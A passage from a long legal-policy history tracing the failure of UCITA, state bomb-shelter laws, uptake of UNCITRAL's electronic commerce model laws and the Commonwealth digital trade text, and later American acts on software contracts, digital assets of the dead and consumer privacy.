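Virginia passed UCITA in 2000 but delayed its effective date until July 2001, and set up a commission to study users' concerns in the meantime. During the debate, film companies, newspaper and magazine publishers, record companies and telecommunications firms negotiated exclusions for themselves. Maryland's version took effect first, on 1 October 2000, with the same exclusions and a partial one for insurers. Maryland's attorney general failed to get consumer transactions excluded but won smaller changes. The most important of these brought UCITA contracts under the state's consumer protection statute.

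That summer the ULC added the industries' exclusions to the official text, including its own version of the insurers' exclusion, but left out Maryland's consumer amendments. The exclusions reduced opposition to the act. Newspaper publishers and much of the entertainment industry had opposed it in 1999, but in September 2000 Nimmer wrote that no part of the information industries did. Insurers were still dissatisfied and continued to oppose the act in other states.

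The two enactments also put people in other states at risk, because a publisher in any state could write Maryland's law and courts into its licences. Iowa's legislature responded in 2000 with what lawyers called a bomb-shelter law, which shielded residents by barring Iowa courts from applying another state's UCITA under a contract clause. If Nora sued her publisher in Iowa, the clause choosing Maryland law would have no effect. The statute could not bind a judge in Maryland, however, so she had less protection if the licence also required her to sue there.

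West Virginia and North Carolina passed bomb-shelter laws in 2001, and Vermont did so in 2003. Iowa's was temporary at first, but the legislature removed its expiry date in 2003. The attorneys general of Iowa, West Virginia and Vermont had all signed the 1999 letters against UCITA.

The bomb-shelter statutes directly challenged Kobayashi and Ribstein's idea that choice-of-law clauses could make one state's statute the national standard. Some states resisted these clauses more strongly once they knew which law the clauses would bring in.

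### Amendments and withdrawal

The ULC then sought the ABA's approval. The ABA's section on injury and insurance law wanted the House of Delegates to oppose UCITA everywhere. In August 2001 the ABA postponed that vote and appointed a working group to study the act. The ULC agreed not to promote the act in the legislatures during the review, but companies such as Microsoft and AOL could still do so, according to the American Library Association's *Summary Report of UCITA Activities* (2002).

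In November 2001 a ULC committee met in Washington to consider more than 70 proposed amendments, 39 of them from AFFECT. It recommended 19 the next month. The ABA's working group still recommended a complete redraft. In a report that eight of its nine members signed in January 2002, it called the text "daunting even for knowledgeable lawyers" and said the act would not provide the clarity and certainty that are the main purpose of a uniform law. This criticism was especially damaging because supporters had presented clarity as one of the act's chief benefits.

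The ULC tried to answer on both wording and substance. It asked a small group of commissioners to make the text clearer without changing any policy. NCCUSL's *Report of Subcommittee on Clarity* (2002) recommended subheadings, more examples and some rearrangement, and defended the act by estimating that as much as 75% of its text came from the UCC, UETA and other existing sources. Proposals on substance went further:

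- Consumer protection law would prevail wherever it gave customers more protection than the act did.
- Publishers could no longer forbid lawful public comment on the quality of products generally available to the public.
- Customers could escape a clause choosing a court by showing that it was either unreasonable or unjust.
- The drafters would drop the section that let the parties bring other transactions under the act.

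The commissioners adopted 38 amendments that summer, but some had already lost faith in UCITA. A large group had reportedly signed a petition to reclassify it as a model act, which would not have needed ABA approval, according to Insurance Journal's *AAI Pleased That Problems with UCITA Restrictions on Software Agreements Being Recognized* (2002). The sponsors withdrew the petition. In September the ULC's executive board removed UCITA from its list of acts for active promotion, although the president said promotion would continue in 2003.

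In February 2003, the ULC withdrew its request for the ABA's approval of the act at the ABA's meeting in Seattle, and the delegates took no position on it. An Oklahoma bill died in a Senate committee at about the same time, and one in Nevada failed soon afterwards. On 1 August 2003, the ULC announced that it had dismissed the committee responsible for the act and would spend nothing more on promoting it. AFFECT counted more than 20 states that had considered UCITA since Virginia and Maryland enacted it in 2000. The ULC never formally downgraded the act, and it remained in force in those two states.

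### Capture or politics

K. King Burnett, the ULC's president, gave the ULC's explanation in a letter to the commissioners, which the American Library Association's *ALA News Re. NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release* (2003) quotes at length. Burnett wrote that groundbreaking legislation is often ahead of its time or causes political upheaval. He blamed "intense and incessant politics" by some consumer groups, insurance companies and libraries, who had opposed the act "without the suggestion of concrete alternatives". Braucher replied that the act had "fundamental policy problems", and the president of AFFECT said that both the act and its timing were wrong.

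Burnett was wrong about the opponents' alternatives. The UCITA Standby Committee's *Agenda* (2001) for the November meeting sets out AFFECT's replacement wording beside the official text, section by section. One proposal would have allowed customers unlimited users if the contract did not specify a number. The committee had reasonable objections to some of the proposals, and warned that this one might conflict with federal copyright law. Burnett could more accurately have written that the opponents had no complete rival statute. Braucher thought consumers were better off under existing law than under a text as flawed as UCITA's.

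After the ULC withdrew, AFFECT published 12 principles for fair trade in software and other digital products. Under these principles, customers should be able to see the terms while shopping, learn of significant known defects and settle disputes near home. They should also control their own computers and data, and be free to study, criticise and pass on what they buy. The principles address the main complaints about UCITA almost point by point, so they show what its opponents wanted. But they had no statutory wording, and no legislature had to decide whether they would work.

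Evidence supports the critics' claim of capture, meaning that the industry the act would govern controlled its drafting. The fundamentals were apparently in place before most consumer advocates arrived. The committee resisted two resolutions from its own partner. When legislators changed the act, the ULC accepted the changes that industries had negotiated but not those that protected consumers. Most of this evidence comes from opponents, but the ULC's published text confirms the exclusions.

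Parts of UCITA do not fit the simplest version of capture. It created some warranties that Article 2 lacked, and from 2000 it restricted remote disabling more tightly than existing law. Schwartz and Scott's theory of private legislatures may fit better. The rules on accepting a licence were precise and favoured publishers, as the theory predicts where one group dominates. On criticism and reverse engineering, where publishers faced organised journalists, engineers and academics, the drafters left judges to decide under the standard of public policy.

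Capture explains the text of the act better than its defeat. Critics had also blamed capture for the UCC's articles on cheques and bank deposits, yet almost every state enacted those. Razook argues in *The Politics and Promise of UCITA* that business customers made the difference. Companies that trade in goods both buy and sell, so they can accept terms that favour sellers. Most software customers never license software to anyone, and they include insurers, manufacturers and retailers with their own lobbyists. The drafters therefore lost the support of businesses that had helped to get the UCC enacted. Burnett's letter, which names insurance companies among the opponents, is consistent with this.

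The location of the industry seems to have mattered less than theories of trade costs and spillovers suggest. Virginia, the home of AOL, enacted UCITA, but Washington, the home of Microsoft, and California never did, and their attorneys general had opposed it. The act itself may have reduced the incentive for other states to enact it, since a company in Washington could choose Virginia's law by contract.

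### The two acts of 1999

UETA and UCITA make an unusually close comparison, because the same body approved them on the same day for the same legislatures.

| | UETA | UCITA |
|---|---|---|
| States enacting by the end of 2000 | 23 | 2 |
| Main purpose | Gives electronic records the same standing as paper | Sets rules for software and information contracts |
| Organised business opposition | None determined to defeat it | Insurers, retailers, manufacturers and others |
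| Position of the ALI | Not a sponsor | Withdrew from the project in 1999 |
| Federal law | Gave states a reason to enact from June 2000 | No comparable incentive |

Neither the ULC's general reputation nor legislators' hostility to technology laws can explain the gap between UETA and UCITA, and neither can industry backing, which both acts had. The clearest evidence comes from Iowa, where the legislature put the bomb shelter against UCITA inside the statute that enacted UETA, accepting one ULC act and blocking the other in a single vote. Individual experts also judged the two acts differently. Chow, who served on both drafting committees, strongly supported UETA and strongly opposed UCITA in *Comments of Stephen Y. Chow*.

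The acts differed in so many ways that it is harder to tell which of the remaining differences mattered most, but other evidence helps to rule some out. The federal incentive came too late to explain the early gap. The ALI's absence does not by itself explain UCITA's failure, since the ALI did not sponsor UETA either, though its public refusal to continue may have done more harm than never having been involved. UCITA was long and difficult, with 66 definitions in its second section, but the UCC is longer.

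The remaining explanations for UCITA's failure are its content and the conduct of its drafters. UCITA decided disputes between organised groups, whereas UETA mostly avoided them. Kaner, who also attended some of UETA's drafting meetings, thought that committee's process was excellent. But UETA's committee could leave the hardest questions of contract law to others, which made it easier to run good meetings, so his praise is weak evidence that a more open committee could have saved UCITA.

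## The UN model laws on electronic commerce, 1996 to 2026

UNCITRAL has adopted six texts on electronic commerce since 1996 and offered them all to the same governments, with results as uneven as those of UETA and UCITA. Laws in 88 countries follow or draw on the oldest, the Model Law on Electronic Commerce of 1996, while no country has enacted the 2022 text.

### Finding an electronic equivalent for paper

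Block-Lieb's 2026 history, *International Commercial Law and Innovation in Global Digital Markets*, traces UNCITRAL's work on electronic commerce to a three-page document from 1985. UNCITRAL's secretariat had found few problems with using computer records as evidence in court. The serious obstacle was the many rules that required documents to be on paper or signed. The document asked governments to review those rules, and the 1996 Model Law showed them how to remove this obstacle without rewriting each rule.

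The 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce applies functional equivalence by stating, for each kind of paper rule, what an electronic record must do to serve the same purpose. A rule requiring writing, for example, lets people reread the terms later, so electronic information counts as writing if it is "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". An email passes this test, unlike an unrecorded phone call.

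Rules that require an original document are harder. Suppose a customs office demands the original of a laboratory certificate stating that a shipment of coffee contains 0.02 mg of a pesticide per kilogram. On paper, the demand protects against tampering, because an erased figure leaves marks that a photocopy may hide. It makes no sense to ask for the first copy of a computer file, since every copy is identical. The drafters therefore made the law ask about tampering directly. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025) restates the rule with two conditions:

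1. There is a reliable assurance that the information has remained complete and unaltered since the certificate first existed in its final form. Incidental changes from sending or storing it, such as a new file date, do not matter.
2. The customs office can open the file later and keep it.

If the laboratory emails a PDF and customs can check the figure against the laboratory's own register, the certificate should satisfy both conditions. If the exporter forwards an editable file and nobody can show that the figure wasn't changed from 0.2, the certificate fails the first condition, even if it is genuine. If the laboratory issued the certificate on paper and the exporter scanned it, the assurance must cover the scanning too. How strong the assurance must be depends on the circumstances, including the document's purpose, so a certificate for a shipload may need stronger assurance than one for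 a sample. Because the standard is flexible, the parties may not know whether their method was good enough until a court decides.

The method runs into difficulty with the bill of lading, the document a carrier issues for goods at sea. The paper original guards against tampering, but it also gives its holder the right to claim the cargo. If the bill were an ordinary electronic file, two people could hold identical, unaltered copies and both claim the cargo. The 2017 Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records addresses this by treating exclusive control over one identifiable record as the equivalent of possessing the paper. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a column in a Canadian online legal magazine, counts seven features that such a record must establish reliably, each with its own criteria. A trader could use the 1996 law with an ordinary email account, but the 2017 law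 is of little use until somebody builds a system to track who controls a record.

### Uptake, allowing for age

UNCITRAL's totals for its model laws use the loose definition of enactment described earlier. Older laws have had more time to be enacted, so the table also compares the laws at the same age. Its last two columns count the states that had enacted each law by the end of the fourth and ninth calendar years after adoption, which for the 1996 law means 2000 and 2005.

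| Text | Age in December 2026 | Latest total | After four years | After nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) | 30 years | 88 states, 171 jurisdictions | At least 15 | At least 30 |
| Model Law on Electronic Signatures (2001) | 25 years | 40 states, 42 jurisdictions | At least 8 | At least 24 |
| Electronic Communications Convention (2005) | 21 years | 21 parties | 0 | 6 |
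| Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records (2017) | 9 years | 13 states | 6 | 13 |
| Model Law on Identity Management and Trust Services (2022) | 4 years | 0 | 0 | |
| Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) | 2 years | None reported by the end of 2025 | | |

The early figures are minimums because UNCITRAL shows only the latest date for a state that has rewritten its law. This affects nine states on the 1996 list and two on the 2001 list.

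Some of the gaps between the laws narrow when they are compared at the same age. After nine years, the signature law was not far behind the 1996 law, though it is often treated as a disappointment. The 2017 law reached fewer than half as many states in the same time, but it is now gaining states faster than the older texts. Between UNCITRAL's count of January 2025 and the latest one, it gained three states, the 1996 law gained one and the signature law none. UNCITRAL (2026) still listed no state as having adopted the 2022 law in an overview dated 1 September. That is a poor start for a text that took ten working-group sessions, but the 2005 convention had no parties at the same age either.

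Of the 13 countries counted for the 2017 law, eight have a national law based on the whole text: Bahrain, Belize, France, Kiribati, Papua New Guinea, Paraguay, Singapore and Timor-Leste. UNCITRAL notes that the laws of China, the Marshall Islands and the United Kingdom are only influenced by it. China's law covers only bills of lading, and Mauritius's covers only bills of exchange, which are orders to pay money. In the United Arab Emirates, only Abu Dhabi's financial free zone has enacted the text.

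The British law may still matter more than any of these, because English law governs many of the world's shipping documents. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat, worldwide use of electronic bills of lading more than doubled in the year after the act took effect in 2023. But the Secretariat promotes the reform, and the big container lines were also pushing electronic bills at the time, so the act probably caused only part of the increase.

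The number of parties to the 2005 convention understates its influence. UNCITRAL's table for the 1996 law marks 36 countries whose statutes also include the convention's main provisions, counting two that appear only through a free zone or an overseas territory. Only eight of the 36 have joined the convention. Castellani (2022), in *UNCITRAL texts on e-commerce*, put the number of states enacting the convention's provisions at more than 20. Legislatures have in effect used the convention as an update to the 1996 law, adopting its newer rules on matters such as typing errors in dealings with a machine.

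Few of them joined, because a country that has copied the rules already has most of what its traders need at home, and a treaty adds an international obligation. Cost is not the reason, since UNCITRAL points out that membership has no financial implications and requires no national office or reporting. Of the 18 states that signed, ten have never ratified, including China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Some that did join limited their commitment. According to UNCITRAL's list of declarations, Singapore excluded land sales, wills and trusts, Thailand excluded contracts with its own state agencies, and Russia applies the convention only where the parties to a contract have agreed to it.

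### Laws already in place

Countries that already have a workable statute rarely adopt the next model law. By the end of 2000, 13 countries had passed laws based on the 1996 model law, not counting China and the United Kingdom, where only territories had done so. Only three of the 13 (Colombia, India and Mexico) later enacted the 2001 model law on electronic signatures. Canada did not, and according to a column in Slaw, it had adopted none of the later model laws either.

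According to the status tables, 31 of the 40 countries that enacted the signature law enacted the 1996 law in the same year. The 1996 law already had an article on signatures, so countries that had enacted it had little to gain from a separate signature law. The United States and the European Union had also passed their own signature laws before UNCITRAL finished its version.

Block-Lieb gives a different reason, arguing that the working group was so enthusiastic about public-key cryptography, the method behind Utah's digital signatures, that it neglected simpler methods. The 2001 law does resemble the older tiered statutes in some ways. UNCITRAL says the law aims to set criteria of technical reliability for treating an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one. The law also gives duties to the signer, the certification company and the person relying on the signature, according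 to a Department of Justice Canada report.

However, the critics Block-Lieb cites, Winn (2001) and Biddle (1997), wrote mainly about existing signature laws and the market for certificates, too early to observe how UNCITRAL's text fared. The explanation also fits the 2005 convention badly, because the convention has no rules on certificates or the companies that issue them, yet it attracted fewer states than the signature law.

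There is better evidence that countries disagreed about signatures. UNCITRAL marks 22 states as having followed the 1996 law except on certification and electronic signatures, and only four of those appear on its list for the 2001 law. These legislatures accepted the general principle that an electronic record can serve in place of paper, but kept their own signature rules.

### Trade, treaties and help with drafting

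Block-Lieb, who also wrote *Global Lawmakers* (2017), a study of how UNCITRAL makes law, with Terence Halliday, argues that business wanted these reforms. Commercial interests sought common rules on electronic records and took part in negotiating them through international organisations, which helps to explain why the texts exist. Block-Lieb also says that cross-border electronic commerce did not flourish until international law had shown countries how to move away from paper. Yet companies in Germany, Japan, Italy and Brazil trade electronically, and those countries are not on the list of states that adopted the 1996 law, so a country could remove its paper requirements without UNCITRAL's text.

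Trade demand explains more about the adoption of the 2017 law. Eight of the 13 enactments came in the same year as a new or revised general law on electronic commerce. The other five, in China, France, Mauritius, Singapore and the United Kingdom, were separate reforms. Apart from Mauritius, these are large trading economies or major ports, where banks and carriers handle enough bills of lading to justify a separate law.

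Canada's change of position supports the same conclusion. In its column on the Commonwealth text, Slaw reported little Canadian interest in the 2017 law and suggested that this might change once electronic bills became more common. Slaw has since reported that a federal economic bill, C-39, would enact the 2017 law for international trade almost as UNCITRAL wrote it.

Trade agreements increasingly refer to UNCITRAL's texts, but they seem to confirm existing enactments more than prompt new ones. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement signed in 2018, requires its members to keep their laws consistent with the principles of the 1996 law or the 2005 convention. Eight of its 11 original members are on the 1996 list, and all eight had legislated before signing. The other three, Chile, Japan and Peru, could join because consistency with the principles is enough.

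Small countries have been among the readiest to enact the 2017 law. Seven of its 13 adopters are on the UN's list of small island developing states, which includes Belize and Singapore. A shortage of legislative drafters is nevertheless a common explanation for low uptake, and the Commonwealth Secretariat cites limited capacity as a difficulty for many of its members. But a finished text saves work for a small ministry of justice, and Timor-Leste passed the 1996, 2001 and 2017 texts together in 2024. Limited capacity seems to affect when a country legislates more than whether it will, and it gives the country a reason to pass related laws together.

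The effect of UNCITRAL's own help is harder to assess, partly because governments that ask for help are often planning to legislate anyway. UNCITRAL (2026) reports that in 2025 its staff supported workshops or seminars on the 2017 law in Egypt, Morocco and the Philippines. None of the three had enacted it by September 2026, but a year is a short time to pass a statute. Malaysia enacted the model law on cross-border insolvency in the same year that UNCITRAL helped with a workshop on it, but a national committee was already working on adoption.

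UNCITRAL's capacity to help is also under pressure. Its report mentions financial difficulties, and *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), by ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre that sent observers, reports that the Commission's session that summer was shortened to two weeks. Nearly half of that time went on reforming how investment disputes are settled.

The scope of a text also matters, as a project from the same years shows. In 2004 UNCITRAL disbanded its electronic commerce group and set up another to solve the problem of paper transport documents. According to Block-Lieb, industry and professional bodies saw an opening for a much larger project, and the new group accepted an international maritime law association's proposal to rewrite the treaties on carriage by sea. The resulting Rotterdam Rules of 2008 cover carriers' liability for lost or damaged cargo as well as electronic documents. By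 September 2026 five countries had ratified them, and they were still not in force. Electronic documents had to wait for the 2017 law, which did not change the rules on liability.

### Several texts in one statute

The Commonwealth is an association of 56 countries, most of which inherited English common law. In 2002 it published a model statute that its members could use to enact UNCITRAL's 1996 law. Its members have since enacted that law at a far higher rate than other countries.

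| | On the list for the 1996 law | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth members, excluding the United Kingdom | 45 of 55 | 82% |
| Other UN members | 42 of 137 | 31% |

At least 29 of the 45 laws date from after 2002, which is consistent with the model statute having helped. Shared legal traditions probably helped too, since a statute drafted for Barbados needs little adjustment for Belize. But the list for the 2017 law includes only six Commonwealth members, counting the United Kingdom.

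The Commonwealth adopted its Model Law on Digital Trade in September 2025 to close that gap. It replaces the 2002 text and combines the 1996 rules on paper and originals with material from all of UNCITRAL's later texts on electronic commerce, including the one on automated contracting. Atkinson (2026) describes it section by section and points out that a country could enact the whole body of work in one legislative action.

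The Commonwealth text combines the UN model laws where they overlap. The laws on transferable records and on identity services each have their own tests of whether a system is reliable, so courts in a country that enacted both would have to reconcile two similar lists. The Commonwealth text has a single section on reliability instead. ICLRC (2025) also had to merge provisions when it surveyed national laws against six UNCITRAL texts, because so many appeared more than once.

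The reliability section lists factors to weigh, so a user still cannot look up whether a system is reliable. According to Slaw's column, UNCITRAL addresses this by letting a country designate an expert body, such as a trade association or public agency, to assess a system beforehand. An approved system is then presumed reliable. This gives traders some of the certainty that the 1996 rule on originals lacks, but it also restores the privileged tier that many countries avoided in their signature laws.

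The Commonwealth text departs from its sources on consent. UNCITRAL's earlier texts assumed that nobody had to accept electronic information unless they had agreed to, if only by conduct. The Commonwealth text puts that rule in square brackets, so each country can decide whether to include it. The accompanying guide argues that most people now deal electronically and that the reliability tests protect them. In a country that omits the rule, people would not have the general right to insist on paper that UETA preserves.

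The record gives some support to bundling, since countries have usually adopted the signature law, and often the 2017 law, while passing or rewriting a general statute. But 45 members already have such a statute, and each would have to reopen it. A government that only wants electronic bills of lading can pass a short separate law, as Britain did.

Members may also prefer a different approach to possession. Atkinson notes that Britain's act extended the ordinary idea of possession to electronic documents, whereas Singapore created a separate concept of control, which the Commonwealth text also uses. The bundle also includes regulatory provisions, such as duties for companies that verify identity or hold commercial data. These provisions need supervision and may attract opponents, who could also delay the uncontroversial parts.

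St Kitts and Nevis was the first member to begin the formal process, with a consultation in November 2025. Its existing law was passed in 2011, so it will be an early test of whether a country will replace a working statute. A country that enacted the full Commonwealth text would also enact much of UNCITRAL's 2022 law on identity and trust services. As of September 2026, no country was listed as having enacted that law.

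## Later American technology acts, 2009 to 2026

While UNCITRAL was adding to its texts, American drafting bodies had to decide what to do after UCITA. The ALI, which had left that project in 1999, wrote new software contract rules for judges, so no legislature had to pass them. The ULC kept writing acts for the states, first on dead people's online accounts, then on personal data and, working with the ALI again, on digital assets. All three met resistance within a year of approval, and legislatures treated them very differently.

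### Software rules addressed to judges

On 19 May 2009 the ALI's members unanimously approved the Principles of the Law of Software Contracts. Hillman and O'Rourke (2009), the two law professors who drafted them, explain in *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* that a principle becomes law only when a court adopts it. A judge may apply a provision as the rule in a case, or use it as a guide to the UCC or to earlier decisions. A court can also accept one section and ignore the rest, which a legislature voting on a uniform act rarely does.

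The drafters of the ALI's principles avoided some of UCITA's difficulties by covering less. *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, in Communications of the ACM, says they left out digital media and databases to avoid the trap of trying to cover all digital information. UCITA's sponsors eventually prohibited remote disabling altogether in 2002, but the ALI's principles prohibit it only in consumer sales and in standard-form sales of generally available software. In other deals, the vendor needs a conspicuous term in the contract, must give the customer notice and a chance to put things right, and must then get a court order.

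Under the disputed provision, section 3.05(b), anyone who transfers software for money promises that it "contains no material hidden defects" that they knew of at the time, and no contract term can remove the promise. In the earlier example, UCITA did not require the publisher of Nora's faulty accounts program to disclose defects it knew about. Section 3.05(b) would make the publisher liable if it knew of the fault when it sold the program, the fault deprived her of substantially what she had paid for, and the testing expected of her would not have found it. The publisher would not be liable merely because it had tested carelessly or had received a complaint that it had not yet had a reasonable time to investigate. It could also avoid liability by disclosing the fault before the sale.

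Five days before the vote, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which represents developers of the open-source operating system Linux, sent the ALI a joint letter. It asked for a delay so that developers and distributors could be consulted, according to The Register's *Linux group, Microsoft form unholy alliance against US lawyers* (2009). Gutierrez (2009), writing for Microsoft in *Different Business Models, Common Concerns*, argued that some provisions did not reflect existing law and could disrupt a market that was working well. The Linux Foundation (2009) predicted a great deal of unnecessary litigation. It also objected that people had to join the ALI to take part and pay to see the drafts, and that there was no public review before publication.

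Hillman and O'Rourke replied that section 3.05(b) only restated existing duties. Contract law already requires a party to reveal important facts that the other side cannot reasonably discover, and tort law punishes fraudulent concealment. This is mostly right, but the section made a customer's case easier because it requires only knowledge, while a fraud claim requires proof of intent to deceive. The drafters answered that courts would usually infer intent from knowledge anyway.

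The complaint about procedure is harder to accept from Microsoft than from small open-source projects. Hillman and O'Rourke had worked for over five years with a liaison from the Business Software Alliance, the publishers' trade group, and heard these concerns only in the last two weeks. Kaner, a critic of UCITA who had also helped with the principles, points out in *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts approved* (2009) that proposals to make publishers disclose defects had circulated since 1995. He adds that the principles exempt open-source software from the disclosure rule. The drafters describe a narrower exemption, which covers only software the recipient does not pay for. On that reading, a free copy of Linux is exempt, but a company that sells one may not be.

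The ALI approved the text without the delay. Opponents of UCITA who lost in the drafting committee could take their case to the state legislatures, but opponents of the principles had no comparable forum, and no one had to apply the principles.

Courts have made very little use of the ALI's Principles of the Law of Software Contracts. On the day of the ALI's vote, the Indiana Supreme Court decided *Conwell v. Gray Loon Outdoor Marketing Group* (Shepard, 2009), a case about a company that sold square-inch plots of land in all 50 states. A marketing firm had built the company's website and then billed it $5,224.50 for changes without ever quoting a price. The opinion mentions UCITA and the ALI's project as attempts to address the difficulty judges have with software. The court then applied the usual test of whether the deal was mainly for goods or for services. It held that designing and hosting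 one customer's website was a service, so the common law applied and the company had to pay.

Whether the UCC or the common law governs a software contract can decide who wins a dispute, because the UCC requires a seller of goods to deliver a product without defects, while the common law accepts substantial performance. Gottlieb (2015), in *Installation Failure*, argued that courts were inconsistent in applying the test for which law governs software, and should use the ALI's principles instead whenever software was a substantial part of a contract. Almost six years after the ALI's vote, Gottlieb found that no court had cited the principles as authority in a software dispute. Rustad (2019), in *A Commercial Law for Software Contracting*, found courts still stretching the UCC's sales article to cover software, and urged the ULC and the ALI to write a new Article 2B.

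Part of the reason is that lawyers argue from statutes and precedents that bind the court, and the principles are neither. In an earlier Indiana case that Shepard describes, the court applied the UCC to software modules partly because both sides assumed it applied. A judge who hears no argument for the principles has little reason to look for them. A customer like Nora, who bought a $60 program, will seldom bring the lawsuit in which a court could adopt section 3.05(b).

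### Dead people's accounts, drafted twice

An executor gathers a dead person's property, pays the debts and passes on what is left. Much of the information this requires used to arrive on paper, but by the 2010s it was often in an email account that the executor could not open. Guessing the password might breach the provider's terms, and the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits the provider from disclosing the contents of messages without the consent of someone entitled to give it.

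The ULC's Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act of 2014 let an executor act in the dead person's place. It treated the executor as having the user's consent under the federal law. It also cancelled any term of service that blocked an executor, unless the user had agreed to that term separately from the rest. A fiduciary is someone who manages property for another, so the act also covered trustees, court-appointed guardians of property and people acting under a power of attorney.

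Internet companies replied that a state could not supply the consent that federal law required, and that they would risk liability if they obeyed. Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to disclosing the private messages of people who had never been asked, including messages others had sent them. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, circulated a competing bill, which Virginia enacted in 2015. Legislators in many states introduced the uniform act, but Bequest's *UFADAA, Revised* (2023) reports that only Delaware enacted a version before the ULC replaced it.

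The commissioners approved the replacement in 2015. The Digital Beyond's *Final Revised UFADA Now Available* (2015) describes it as a compromise between the ULC and its industry opponents. The new text, which a Rhode Island bill (Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Probate Practice and Procedure*, 2019) would have put in place of that state's older law on dead people's email, ranks the possible sources of instructions:

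1. Some providers offer an online tool for choosing what happens to an account. Google lets users name people to receive their data, and Facebook lets them name someone to look after their page. A choice made there prevails over a will, as long as the user could change it at any time.
2. If the user made no such choice, instructions in a will, trust or power of attorney prevail over the provider's ordinary terms.
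3. If there are no instructions at all, the provider's terms decide.

The act also treats the text of messages differently from the record of them. An executor can get the text only if the user consented. Without consent, the executor can normally get a catalogue, which lists the people the user corresponded with, their addresses, and the date and time of each message.

| Situation | 2014 act | 2015 act |
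|---|---|---|
| Rosa left no instructions, and the provider's terms do not mention death | Paul may read her messages, if federal law allows the provider to disclose them | Paul gets the catalogue but not the messages |
| Her will lets Paul read her messages | He may read them | He may read them |
| Her will names Paul, but she named her sister in the provider's online tool | No specific rule | The sister gets access |
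| She left no instructions, and the provider's terms close accounts at death | The term has no effect unless she agreed to it separately | The provider's terms prevail |

The last row matters in practice. According to Trust & Will's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act*, Yahoo's terms made accounts non-transferable and ended them when the user died. The revision therefore gave back to the companies much of the control the 2014 act would have taken. It also let them charge a reasonable fee and choose whether to open an account to the executor or only hand over copies.

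Executors kept access to the catalogue of messages, which is valuable. If it shows a monthly message from a stockbroker, Paul can infer that his mother had an account there and write to the broker. The privacy groups won their main point, that silence should not count as consent to read the messages themselves. Facebook and Google had opposed the first act but supported the second, and the kit for legislators on the Uniform Law Commission's page for the *Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* contains a file under each company's name.

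Oregon was the first state to enact the revised act, in March 2016, according to Goldsmith's *Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets and Accounts*. Wyoming followed within days, as JD Supra's *Oregon and Wyoming Enact Model Digital* reports, and Colorado in April. Virginia replaced NetChoice's bill with the uniform act in 2017. More than 40 states have now enacted the revision, and Law Commentary's *(When) Will Massachusetts and Oklahoma Join the Growing List of RUFADAA States?* treats those two states as holdouts. The total depends a little on the ULC's judgment, because it counts Delaware's earlier statute as functionally equivalent to the revision. ThinkAdvisor's *Summary and Status of State-Level Legislation on Digital Assets* (2024) reports this as of November 2017.

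Few comparisons of uniform acts are as close as this one, because the ULC offered the same legislatures two texts on the same subject a year apart. It can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the changed coalition, because the first caused the second. It does show that the 2014 act didn't stall for lack of interest in the subject. UCITA's sponsors had also amended their act to satisfy opponents, without success, but they did so two years after the first enactments, and their opponents had dozens of different complaints. The opponents of the 2014 act mostly wanted one default reversed, and the ULC already knew from the NetChoice bill what the companies would accept.

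Under the act, if a person dies without having used an online tool or mentioned email in a will, relatives cannot read the messages, even if the person would not have minded. ThinkAdvisor's *What uniform state laws are in place to safeguard digital assets* (2024) describes the act as carrying out the user's estate plan, which is true only for users who made one.

### A privacy act with a rival already in the field

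The ULC began drafting a privacy act in 2019, the year after California passed the first broad state statute on consumers' personal data. Outside advisers and observers took part, including the Future of Privacy Forum, which published *Uniform Law Commission Finalizes Model State Privacy Law*. The commissioners approved the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in July 2021. The vote was 52 to 1, according to *Skepticism clouds ULC's pitch for uniform state privacy legislation*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP).

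The act's rules for using personal data depended on whether the use was compatible with the reason the company collected the data. A shop that sells running shoes online could use a customer's address and purchase history to deliver the order, prevent fraud and show the customer targeted advertising, without asking. An incompatible use required notice and a chance to refuse, or express consent if the data were sensitive. Customers could see and correct their data but had no right to make the shop delete it. JD Supra's *Understanding the ULC's Model Privacy* quotes the ULC's description of this approach as "more practical, more flexible, and less costly" than other models.

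Four months before the ULC's vote, Virginia passed a different kind of law. The shoe shop's customer in Virginia can have the data deleted, take a copy elsewhere, and refuse targeted advertising, the sale of the data and certain kinds of automated profiling. The shop needs consent to use sensitive data such as health information. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

Virginia took the text of its privacy law from the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Senator Reuven Carlyle had introduced in Washington State in 2019. The Washington Senate passed versions of it in three successive years, but it never became law, mainly because the House wanted individuals to be able to sue. Microsoft, which is based in the state, publicly supported the bill. According to a 2021 Reuters investigation, Amazon drafted the version that Virginia's legislators introduced. Consumer and privacy groups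 in Virginia objected that the bill was weak, but the legislature passed it within weeks.

Colorado enacted a law with the same structure in July 2021, and Utah and Connecticut did so in 2022. By the end of 2024, 19 states had comprehensive privacy statutes, not counting Florida's narrower one, and all except California's used the structure of the Washington bill. No state enacted the uniform act, and legislators introduced it only in Nebraska, Oklahoma and the District of Columbia. The District's bill was requested by the ULC's own local members, the District of Columbia Uniform Law Commission (*Request for introduction of the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act of 2021*, 2021). Senator Mike Flood introduced the act in Nebraska in January 2022 (Koley Jessen, *Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Bill Introduced in Nebraska Legislature*, 2022). It did not pass, and in 2024 Nebraska enacted a statute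 with the Washington structure.

The rival text drew its vocabulary and most of its rights from the European Union's data protection regulation of 2016, so large companies already had systems for receiving requests and tracking data in those terms when the ULC's act arrived. The uniform act would have required them to sort their uses of data by a new test. Privacy advocates disliked it too. *The Uniform Law Commission's "Privacy Bill" Fails to Protect Privacy* (Schroeder, 2022, for the Electronic Privacy Information Center) said that the act did not fit the laws California and Colorado already had and would deepen the differences among states. General Counsel News' *A Critique of the Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Personal Data Protection Act* advised that "no state should adopt it in whole or in part".

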